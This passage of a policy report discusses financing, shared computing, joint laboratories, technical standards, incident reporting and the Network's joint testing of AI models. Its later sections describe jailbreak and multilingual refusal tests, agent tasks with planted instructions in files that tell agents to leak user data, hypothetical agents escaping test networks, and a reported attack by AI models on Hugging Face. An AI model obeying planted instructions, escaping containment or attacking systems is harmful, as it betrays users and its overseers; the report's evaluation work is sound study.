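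The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on voluntary contributions instead. States owe it assessed contributions for its regular budget, but not for its Technical Cooperation Fund, which pays for work such as radiotherapy training and crop research in poorer countries. Each year the members agree on a target for the fund, and the agency tells each state its suggested share. The target was about €90 million a year in the early 2020s, and members usually paid more than nine-tenths of it. That is a good rate for a voluntary fund, but members set the target themselves, taking into account what donors will accept. The agency also approves some projects it has no money for, which wait until a donor volunteers. Developing countries have complained for decades that they can't plan around such funding.

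### The Venice proposal and the Alignment Project

In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Venice and called for Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which states, companies, philanthropists and experts would help set up. The funds would pay for independent safety research and for ways to check a developer's claims without exposing its secrets. States might later use the same methods to check each other. The scientists at the meeting wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. Even 1% would be $1 billion a year for every $100 billion of annual spending.

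The Venice statement leaves open how much each state should pay, who would choose the projects and who would own the results. The UN Secretary-General's report on AI finance deals instead with voluntary funding for capacity-building (listed among the UN's efforts in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025).

The closest existing equivalent of a Venice fund is the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The government partners are British, Canadian and Australian. Other contributors include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists no American or Chinese government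 body among the funders.

Researchers at universities, companies and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply, subject to background checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about £450,000 each if the whole £27 million goes to them. The winners work in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They include LawZero (a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio), economists at Yale and MIT who study how to set rules for AI systems, and Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable. The number of rejected applications suggests that a larger fund could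 find more work to support, although some of those proposals were presumably weak.

The Alignment Project selected teams in two stages. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute screened short proposals for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its plan with a sponsor from the institute. A separate panel judged the final plans so that sponsors did not assess projects they had helped to write. According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025), the teams own what they produce, but the funders get a free worldwide licence to use it. A treaty fund could divide rights the same way, which would give teams a reason to apply and guarantee that every member could use the results.

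The programme shows how hard it is for funders to give up control. OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are chosen (Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*), but the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Both can be true if OpenAI doesn't use criteria of its own. A treaty that let AI companies pay into its fund would do better not to let them score applications this way, since some of the research will examine their own models.

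Governments also want the money they put in to come back to their own researchers and firms, a demand Europeans call *juste retour*, or fair return. Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project, up to $1 million, was specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian institute that passed it on. A small earmark like this does little harm. But if every member insisted on one, the fund would become a set of separate national programmes, and a country with excellent researchers and a small budget would gain very little from it. A treaty could limit this by reserving perhaps a quarter of the money for a fair spread between countries and awarding the rest on merit.

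Grant funds can move quickly. The Alignment Project announced its winners less than seven months after its launch. That speed made things harder for applicants, because the institute recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months and expected them to begin within two weeks of signing. One applicant pointed out that this left no time to recruit anyone. The institute normally pays monthly for work already done, which is difficult for a university without savings, and it does not pay for training.

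Its money is also easy to withdraw. The standard contract lets the British authorities change the size of a grant after reasonable written notice (UK AI Security Institute's *Example of DSIT AISI Grant Funding Agreement*). In February 2026 the government promised a second funding round for that summer, but by August the institute was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. No partner had a legal duty to continue the funding. A treaty with assessed contributions would make it easier for researchers to plan careers and multi-year experiments.

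It is too early to judge the Alignment Project's research. One early paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), is about training a model on material about good behaviour before the final stages of its training. The project funded it jointly with Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation.

### Dividing $100 million

A treaty fund of $100 million a year would spend nearly three times the Alignment Project's total every year. The table divides that sum among states using the UN scale of assessments for 2025–2027, under which no state pays more than 22% or less than 0.001%.

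| State and income group | Share on the UN scale | Bill if all UN members join | Bill if only these five join | Bill if the United States then stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, high | 22.000% | $22.0m | $46.7m | nothing |
| China, upper-middle | 20.004% | $20.0m | $42.5m | $79.7m |
| United Kingdom, high | 3.991% | $4.0m | $8.5m | $15.9m |
| India, lower-middle | 1.106% | $1.1m | $2.3m | $4.4m |
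| The Gambia, low | 0.001% | $1,000 | $2,123 | $3,984 |

With five members, each state's bill is its share divided by the sum of the five shares, 47.102%. The American bill is 22 ÷ 47.102, or 46.7% of the fund.

If the United States stays out and nobody makes up the difference, the five-member fund shrinks to $53.3 million. If the other members cover the gap, China pays four-fifths of the total. China would expect matching influence over the research, and the United Kingdom might well leave, after which China would pay 95%. If all other UN members joined the fund, the gap would be much smaller, at $22 million, and covering it would raise China's bill from $20.0 million to $25.6 million.

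If an AI treaty copied the ozone fund's rules exactly, China and India would not have to pay, because the Montreal Protocol counts them as developing countries. The United States would owe $84.6 million of the five-member total and the United Kingdom $15.4 million. If the United States stayed out, the United Kingdom would owe all of it. American negotiators would be unlikely to accept a rule that exempted their main rival in AI, so the treaty would have to require China to pay, however it treated poorer countries.

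The treaty could also charge companies. The international funds that compensate victims of oil tanker spills are financed by firms in member states, which pay in proportion to the oil they receive by sea. An AI fund could charge developers by the computing power they use or by their sales in member countries. A levy on sales would reach American companies even if the United States did not join, provided that members were willing to collect it and risk retaliation.

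Assessed contributions can still arrive late or not at all. The United States has repeatedly fallen behind on its UN dues, and the UN's main penalty is the loss of a General Assembly vote once a state owes two years of contributions. A research fund could suspend a debtor's computing time or board seat, and keep a year's spending in reserve so that one missed payment wouldn't end experiments halfway through.

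### A shared computing cluster

Some safety experiments need more computing power than a university can afford. With a shared cluster, members pay for the machines or supply chips, and a panel awards time on them. Visiting teams bring their own staff and keep what they discover, usually on condition that they publish. The European Union already runs supercomputers in a similar way. Its joint undertaking and the host country share the cost of a machine, and the EU gets computing time in proportion to its contribution.

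Dividing computing time also helps with *juste retour*, because each member can see what it gets. Members could receive half the time in proportion to their contributions, and the rest could go to the best proposals from any member.

The $100 million fund is too small to buy a cluster that could train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the whole fund would buy about 3,200 chips, leaving nothing for a building, electricity or engineers. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calculates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of such chips. A few thousand would still be useful for studying the internals of open-weight models and testing verification tools, neither of which requires training a new frontier model.

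Slow procurement is a bigger problem for shared computing than for grants. The members would have to agree on a host, invite bids, connect the power and install the machines, and chip makers would release faster models in the meantime. Renting avoids most of the delay. Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which researchers could use without waiting for anyone to build a data centre. But credits from one company make the programme dependent on it, and the US government could order an American provider to cut off some members. A treaty fund could rent from several providers at first and build later if demand proved steady. Either way, it would need tamper-proof records of how people used the machines.

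### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the model that AI proposals cite most often. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and by 2025 it had 25 members. They pay according to national income, and Germany contributes about a fifth of the annual budget, which is well over a billion Swiss francs. Each member has one vote on the council. CERN's own staff build and run the accelerators, while thousands of visiting physicists, paid mostly by their home institutions, carry out the experiments.

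CERN has a mild form of *juste retour*, the practice of giving business back to the member countries that fund a project. It normally buys from the cheapest qualified bidder, but a firm from a member country that has received few contracts can win by matching the lowest price if its first bid was close.

The partners in ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, made a much more expensive choice. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9% each. All seven provide most of their share as finished parts, because each wanted its own industry to learn how to build a reactor. European and South Korean factories made sections of the same steel vessel, and Europe and Japan split production of the reactor's largest magnets. In 2022 ITER's managers found that the edges of some vessel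 sections were too uneven to weld as planned, and that cooling pipes had cracked from corrosion. Repairs took years, and in 2024 the managers moved the start of research from 2025 to 2034, the nine-year delay that Bucknall and colleagues cite, and added about €5 billion to the cost.

A new kind of reactor would have been hard to build under any contract, so the shared manufacturing explains only part of the delay. Still, an AI laboratory should not let members contribute mutually incompatible chips and software instead of cash. ITER's political record is more encouraging. Russia stayed in the project and kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024.

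CERN suits AI safety research less well than its popularity as a model suggests. Its convention forbids work for military purposes and requires it to publish or otherwise share its results. Physicists can easily follow both rules because a new measurement of the Higgs boson has no military use. A safety laboratory could accept the ban on military work, but a duty to publish everything would force it to release the hacking tests and elicitation techniques that members have most reason to keep confidential. An AI laboratory would also have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, whereas no company runs a particle collider that rivals CERN's.

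People also use "CERN for AI" for projects with different aims. The international laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would do safety research and train models too risky for companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, invoked CERN at the Paris summit in February 2025 when she announced €20 billion for large AI data centres, where European scientists and firms could train very large models. If a treaty endorsed a "CERN for AI" without defining its mission, its members could end up paying for either kind of project.

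Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies build frontier AI together, carrying out the largest training runs at heavily secured sites. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment if it went well, absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the cost of frontier training will soon exclude all but the richest companies and states, and that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than one controlled by a single company or government. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. The argument depends on training costs continuing to rise, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved enough to make giant data centres unnecessary.

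Scher and colleagues reject a joint development project as an answer to the danger. They argue that nobody yet knows how to align a very powerful system, so a joint project could build a dangerous one just as a company could. A joint project removes rivalry among its members, which might give them more time to be careful. But one limited to American allies would leave out China and could lead it to race harder.

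A laboratory set up purely for safety could also drift into training powerful models. Its scientists need such models to study, and if companies won't provide them, the scientists will want to train their own. Member governments that have spent billions will also want visible results. The founding treaty could cap the computing power used in any training run at the laboratory and require approval from a board outside its management to exceed the cap. It could also oblige members to make their companies give the laboratory's scientists access to their models, which would remove the strongest justification for training new ones. Few governments today have the legal power to promise such access.

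A grant fund looks like a better first step than a joint laboratory because members can stop funding a disappointing team when its grant ends. A laboratory with a site and permanent staff is much harder to close, even if it has become another frontier developer.

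## How common technical standards are made and given legal force

Treaty members that pay for a joint safety test still need a common standard for running it. Rivals can write one together fairly safely; Bucknall and colleagues give shared protocols their lowest risk ratings. The harder problems are that committees take years to agree on a standard and that a finished one usually has no legal force of its own.

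### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards, SC 42, dates from 2017. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both based in Geneva, run it jointly. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, according to ISO. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Some are private associations, as in the United States, and others are government bodies, as in China. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards. The committee has since published dozens more.

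Suppose one member wants a standard method for testing whether a model can break into computer networks. It submits a proposal, and the participating members have about three months to vote. ISO requires a simple majority, and at least five members must actively support the project and nominate experts. Under the joint rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), those experts form a working group that works by consensus. National bodies appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity.

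Once the group has a draft, each country forms a national position on it. India does this through a "mirror committee" on AI, as the Bureau of Indian Standards explains. The participating members comment on the draft, and the working group revises it until the committee reaches consensus. All ISO members, including countries that took no part in the drafting, then have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if, excluding abstentions, two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative.

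If 30 participating members and 20 other countries all vote, at least 20 of the participating members must vote for the draft, and 13 negative votes from any of the 50 countries will defeat it. The United States and China could not block a standard by themselves at this stage. They have more power in the working group, where a persistent objector can hold up consensus for months.

Developing a standard takes up to 36 months on the default path and about nine on the shortest, according to a chart in *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body. On the default path, ballots and translation alone take 40 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, eight for translation and 12 for the final draft. An approved draft goes straight to publication unless the committee adds another ballot (ISO, 2020).

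Neither ISO nor the IEC pays the experts, so the cost falls on employers and governments. If an engineer costs her employer $150,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time on one standard for three years, the employer pays $90,000 for that work, before travel. A large company can afford to put several people on a committee, but a university or a consumer group may struggle to send one. Even reading the drafts can cost money. DIN, the German standards body, sells the English version of *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, for €173.40 or more.

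### Procedures, tests and pass marks

The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It is a management standard, which covers how an organisation runs itself. A company that follows it must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and audit its own work. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets the standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do.

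A test method specifies how to measure something, and a performance threshold defines what result is good enough. The three kinds of standard are at very different stages of development for frontier AI.

| Kind of standard | Example | Position for frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | published, and some developers hold certificates |
| Test method | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a system sorts items into categories | mostly draft or voluntary guidance; published methods suit narrower systems |
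| Performance threshold | China's pass marks for chatbot answers | no agreed international limit on dangerous capabilities |

China has gone furthest in setting pass marks. A 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, requires developers of public chatbots to test their models on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse. China turned the document into a national standard in 2025. The tests cover the content of answers, including political content, so a model could pass and still be very good at hacking.

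In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a draft guide in early 2026 on testing language models with automated benchmarks. Its AI centre also began an initiative on standards for AI agents, to be led largely by industry. China's industry ministry had set a goal of more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, and of taking part in more than 20 international ones. The American guidance is voluntary, whereas Chinese regulators use TC260's work when they decide whether a chatbot may open to the public. A test method agreed by the two countries would therefore have quite different legal effects in each.

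Some subjects are readier for standards than others. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of AI systems is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacle is getting developers to standardise and adopt the methods. It finds some practices for AI agents well established, but still treats the risks of many agents acting together as a research problem. A committee that set a pass mark for those risks now would mostly be guessing. The Network's guidance on evaluations is easier to revise as the science changes, partly because it is not a formal standard.

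### Europe's delays

The European Union has tried to base an AI law on standards, and its experience is the best evidence on how long that takes. Its AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to "harmonised" standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. It may comply in another way, but must then show that it meets the duty.

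The European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026, records that they missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures they took in October 2025. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public consultation went well, the bodies would skip the final vote and save any remaining comments for the next edition. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

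The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It took effect 41 months after the request. EN 18286 is another management standard, though CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a significant milestone. The rest of the set was still under development in October.

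The European Union amended the AI Act partly because standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Companies waiting for them could not know exactly what regulators would accept.

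Part of the delay came from a decision to write new standards. ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, but it helps an organisation manage its own risks and objectives, while the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that the European committee also turned down joint work with ISO and the IEC on two key standards. Treaty negotiators would face the same choice between quickly adopting a text that fits their purpose badly and taking longer to produce a suitable one.

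Forty-one months is arguably too long for frontier AI, where a test may become too easy within a year. Committees can work faster when they attempt less. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in about ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. The code covers frontier developers, for whom the Commission had still not requested a harmonised standard by October 2026. The trade-off is that following the code gives companies no presumption that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

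A treaty's standards could fix the parts of an evaluation that change slowly, such as how to report the number of attempts, and leave the test questions to a technical body that replaces them every few months. The treaty should also include a default rule that applies if a standard is late. Otherwise, any company that prefers no rule gains by delaying the committee writing the standard.

### Four ways to put a standard into a treaty

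| Method | How the rule changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the standard into the treaty | members amend the treaty, usually by ratifying again | the text goes out of date |
| Refer to a dated edition | members agree to cite a newer edition | an old edition can stay law after experts have replaced it |
| Refer to the latest edition | the standards committee publishes a new edition | members accept rules they haven't seen |
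| Put it in an annex that a technical body can amend | the change takes effect unless enough states object | a state that isn't paying attention can become bound |

Copying a standard's text into the treaty suits a rule that members want to be hard to change, such as a ceiling on computing power. Copying long technical texts also raises a copyright problem, since ISO and the IEC sell their standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. A treaty that relied on standards should pay for free public access to them from the start.

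The Commission uses the second method when it cites EN 18286:2026. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea comes close to the third, since several articles require ships to follow "generally accepted" international rules without naming an edition. That works for shipping because states negotiate most of those rules. Legislatures would probably be less willing to let future editions of an SC 42 standard bind AI developers automatically, since company engineers write much of the text.

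Civil aviation has relied on amendable annexes since the 1944 Chicago Convention. The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a group of states elected by all the members, can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard normally takes effect after about three months unless a majority of members register disapproval. A state that can't or won't comply must notify ICAO of the difference, within 60 days for an amendment, and ICAO tells the other members. Pilots and airlines can use these notices to see where national practice differs from the common rule, but governments often neglect to file them. States may not depart from the rules of the air over the high seas.

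Maritime law shows why negotiators stopped requiring states to explicitly accept every change to a treaty. Under the 1960 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, amendments needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 received it. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments count as accepted after a set period, usually between one and two years, unless more than a third of the parties object or the objectors hold at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Accepted amendments enter into force six months later, but they do not bind states that objected.

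An AI treaty could copy the timetable, but weighting objections by size would be risky. If negotiators replaced ships' tonnage with computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone, because it has more than half of the world's known AI computing capacity. The right to file differences also needs limits. A country that tested models in another language or published results a month later than the rest would do little harm. But if a country opted out of protecting model weights, a thief could steal a model there and use it anywhere, so a treaty should allow no differences on security.

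### What trade law adds

International standards already have some legal force through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules. If a rule has a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows the standard, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they can try to prove otherwise. In 2002 Peru relied on this duty to successfully challenge a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed other species to carry the name if they were suitably labelled.

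A government may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for its aim. A country that wanted stricter AI tests than SC 42 recommended could argue that the standard missed dangerous capabilities. The agreement accepts national security as one such aim, and the WTO's general security exception gives governments further room to depart from standards. Poorer countries also have more freedom to reject standards that don't suit their needs.

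The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers goods, so it clearly applies to a medical scanner that contains AI. A chatbot that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are weaker. Standards set by a closed group of AI powers might also fail to qualify as international standards under the agreement. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body held that an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna fishing did not qualify because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards from an AI treaty body open to every WTO member would be more likely to qualify.

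Enforcement is uncertain too. The WTO's Appellate Body has no members and has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses at the first stage can often stall by appealing. Trade law would give an AI standard some extra weight with regulators, but a treaty couldn't depend on it.

### Accepting another country's test results

If ten countries each require a hacking test before a model goes on sale, a developer may have to pass ten similar tests. Mutual recognition would let it take one. The governments first agree on a test method and on what a testing laboratory must be able to do. An accreditation body in each country inspects that country's laboratories, and the laboratories all test the same sample to see whether their results match. Each government then accepts reports from the others' accredited laboratories, but may reject a report if it has good reason to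 think the test went wrong.

Chemical safety offers a good precedent. Since 1981 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have had to accept one another's data on chemicals if the laboratory used the agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Several non-members, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. The OECD estimates that it saves about €300 million a year. The obligation covers only the data, so one government can still ban a chemical that another permits.

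That division would suit AI, because governments could agree on a model's test score and still disagree about how much risk to accept. But a chemical stays the same after testing, whereas a developer can update a model every week or connect it to new tools. An AI test report would need to identify the exact version, the safeguards in place and the tools available, and it should expire after a major change. The report would be useful only if laboratories in different countries got similar scores from the same model.

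Aviation shows the risk of relying on another country's certification. The Chicago Convention requires members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them meet ICAO's minimum. Other countries relied heavily on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Governments would be wise to have a second laboratory repeat a sample of the most dangerous AI tests.

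### Who writes the standards, and who benefits from weak ones

Companies supply many of the experts on standards committees, and they have a reason to favour standards they already meet. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that more than half of the known members of the European AI committee came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has looked into a complaint about transparency and the mix of experts on the same committee.

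Committees need people who have built and tested large models, and most of those people work for companies. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the OECD also have formal links with SC 42, but no vote. Each national body has one vote, whatever the size of its country's AI industry. This protects small countries less in practice than on paper, because whoever writes the first draft has usually settled most of the questions before the vote. A treaty could fund independent experts and require every expert to declare their employer.

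American officials have worried in particular about Chinese influence. Chinese firms such as ZTE and Dahua proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. In 2019 Huawei and others proposed that the ITU adopt a new design for the internet's basic protocols, which critics said would give governments more control over users. Western governments and internet engineers objected, and the ITU did not adopt it. The case shows that some members tried to use the process for political ends and that others were able to stop them.

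Bucknall and colleagues regard Chinese misuse of standard-setting as the exception. That is plausible for SC 42, because China has one vote there and the secretariat is American. But a vote count doesn't show whether a government pressed its companies to support a proposal, or whether other delegates gave way because they lacked the staff to analyse it. The same concern applies to American firms, which have far more experts than most countries.

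A weak standard can do more harm than no standard if it protects a company from further questions. For example, a German certification body approved the quality management system of the French breast implant maker PIP for years while the company secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. French authorities discovered this in 2010. The auditors had checked PIP's procedures and paperwork but had not tested the implants. An AI developer could likewise hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while releasing a model with serious dangers that nobody had looked for.

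Defenders of standards reply that a company with no standard to meet assesses itself. That is true, and it is a reason to be careful about what legal effect a certificate has. A treaty could treat a management certificate only as evidence of good organisation and still require an independent test of the model. It could also let any member challenge a standard after an incident, and suspend the presumption of compliance while experts review the standard. EU countries can already object formally to a harmonised standard.

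### An incident standard, step by step

To set a common standard for reporting AI incidents, treaty members would first need a definition, and the OECD already has one. Since 2024 it has defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, human or legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident an AI hazard, and it has two terms for more severe cases.

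| OECD term | Meaning in brief | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | harm could plausibly follow | an agent escapes from a test network, and engineers stop it at once |
| AI incident | harm has occurred | an agent copies a small company's customer records |
| Serious AI incident | death, serious injury or other serious harm | an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital and patients die |
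| AI disaster | serious harm that may exceed a society's capacity to cope | an attack cuts off a region's power and water for weeks |

These levels mostly rank harm that has already happened. The attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 might therefore rank below a fatal accident with a warehouse robot, although it was probably a more important warning. In aviation, a "serious incident" is an event that nearly became an accident. An AI treaty could similarly add a second scale for how bad an event could have been.

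China is not an OECD member, so a treaty that included it would need a wider body to approve the definition. A national standards body could propose the OECD text to SC 42, which has a formal link with the OECD, and the 36-month timetable would then begin. To move faster, negotiators could put the definition directly into an annex and let a technical body amend it unless enough states objected.

The standard would also have to specify what goes in a report. A common framework that the OECD published in 2025 has 29 items, only seven of them mandatory. The optional items would make reports more useful, but a developer may not know the answers during an emergency. Members could ask for a short first report and a full one later, as in aviation. Under aviation rules, the investigating state aims to send a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident and publish a final one within 12 months.

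Deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents already differ between jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A treaty could let a developer file one report with its home authority, in a format that every member accepts. The authority would pass serious cases to a secretariat, which would warn the other members. This form of mutual recognition would save companies work without requiring any government to trust a foreign test.

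Some facts should be shared more slowly. If an agent broke in through an unrepaired flaw, a full report would give every government instructions for repeating the attack. The first notice could name the affected software and the protective steps, and leave out the method until a repair was available. Shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, which Bengio and colleagues list among their priorities, would require rules on details like these.

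States then have to use the reports. A government that learned of an escape could ask its own developers whether their test networks had the same weakness, and its AI safety institute could try to reproduce the behaviour. If several countries reported the same failure, the technical body could add a test for it to the annex. Aviation investigators work under a rule that their only purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. A similar rule would encourage AI companies to be candid, although prosecutors and courts would still need their own evidence.

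The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, compiled from news reports. Its totals can rise simply because journalists pay more attention, and a failure inside a laboratory may never appear. Mandatory reporting would capture some of these missing failures. At first, the countries with the most recorded incidents would probably be those with the best reporting, so a treaty that penalized high numbers would encourage its members to report less.

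## How countries test the same AI models together

Three joint exercises by the Network, the group of government institutes planned at the Seoul summit, provide the best public evidence on whether laboratories in different countries get similar scores from the same model. The members wanted to learn how to test models well, and they found that a score can depend heavily on who translated the questions, which settings the testers chose and who marked the answers.

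### The Network

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In early December 2025 they met in San Diego and confirmed a new name and mandate, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the new focus as strengthening the science behind AI evaluation. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network. Dropping "safety" from the name probably changed the Network's work less than it might seem, because its earlier joint exercises were already about testing methods.

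No treaty created the Network, and its members have no legal duty to join an exercise, give anyone access to a model or act on a result. China is not a member. The United States is the only member missing from the lists of participants in the second and third exercises, though the cybersecurity testers in the third exercise used software from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Two exercises on chatbots

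The Network held its first joint exercise in San Francisco in November 2024 and its second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). American, British and Singaporean experts led the first. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, several languages and whether its answers stuck to a text it had been given. The main lesson of this small pilot was that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", a finding recalled in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

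The second exercise tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all.

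Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model then judged each answer, and people from the institutes marked the answers in one to three languages each. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment affected the results.

One model gave acceptable answers more than 80% of the time and the other more than 60%, and every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Protection was strongest for intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaking. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a marker looking only for a clear "no" would miss some.

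These results came from one run per language. The team had run the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the runs consistent enough to use just one. The team also had few human markers, and some translated prompts kept English names or references that made little sense in the new language.

### Testing agents for fraud and data leaks

The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved from testing chatbots to testing agents with tools such as email or a file reader. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two strands. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the second, on cybersecurity.

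The first strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them. In one task, the agent poses as customer service for the phone company Safaricom and sends a customer a fake link.

| Situation | Example | Safe response | Tasks |
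|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | the user asks the agent to find a fake passport | refuse | 93 |
| Planted instruction | a file that the agent opens tells it to send the user's data to a stranger | ignore or refuse the planted instruction without refusing the user's request | 38 |
| Vague or careless request | the user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one contains a password | leave out the password or ask first | 25 |

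For each task, the agent received a request and a choice of simulated tools. It wrote down its reasoning before using a tool, read what the tool returned, and continued until it gave a final answer. Singapore ran all the main tests and sent the full records to the other institutes. People fluent in each language marked every record as a pass or a fail, or as "NA" if a technical failure made it impossible to tell. Canada marked Farsi and Telugu, Singapore marked Hindi, and Australia marked Mandarin. Two AI models also judged the records. The organisers kept these verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid swaying the human markers, a lesson from the previous exercise.

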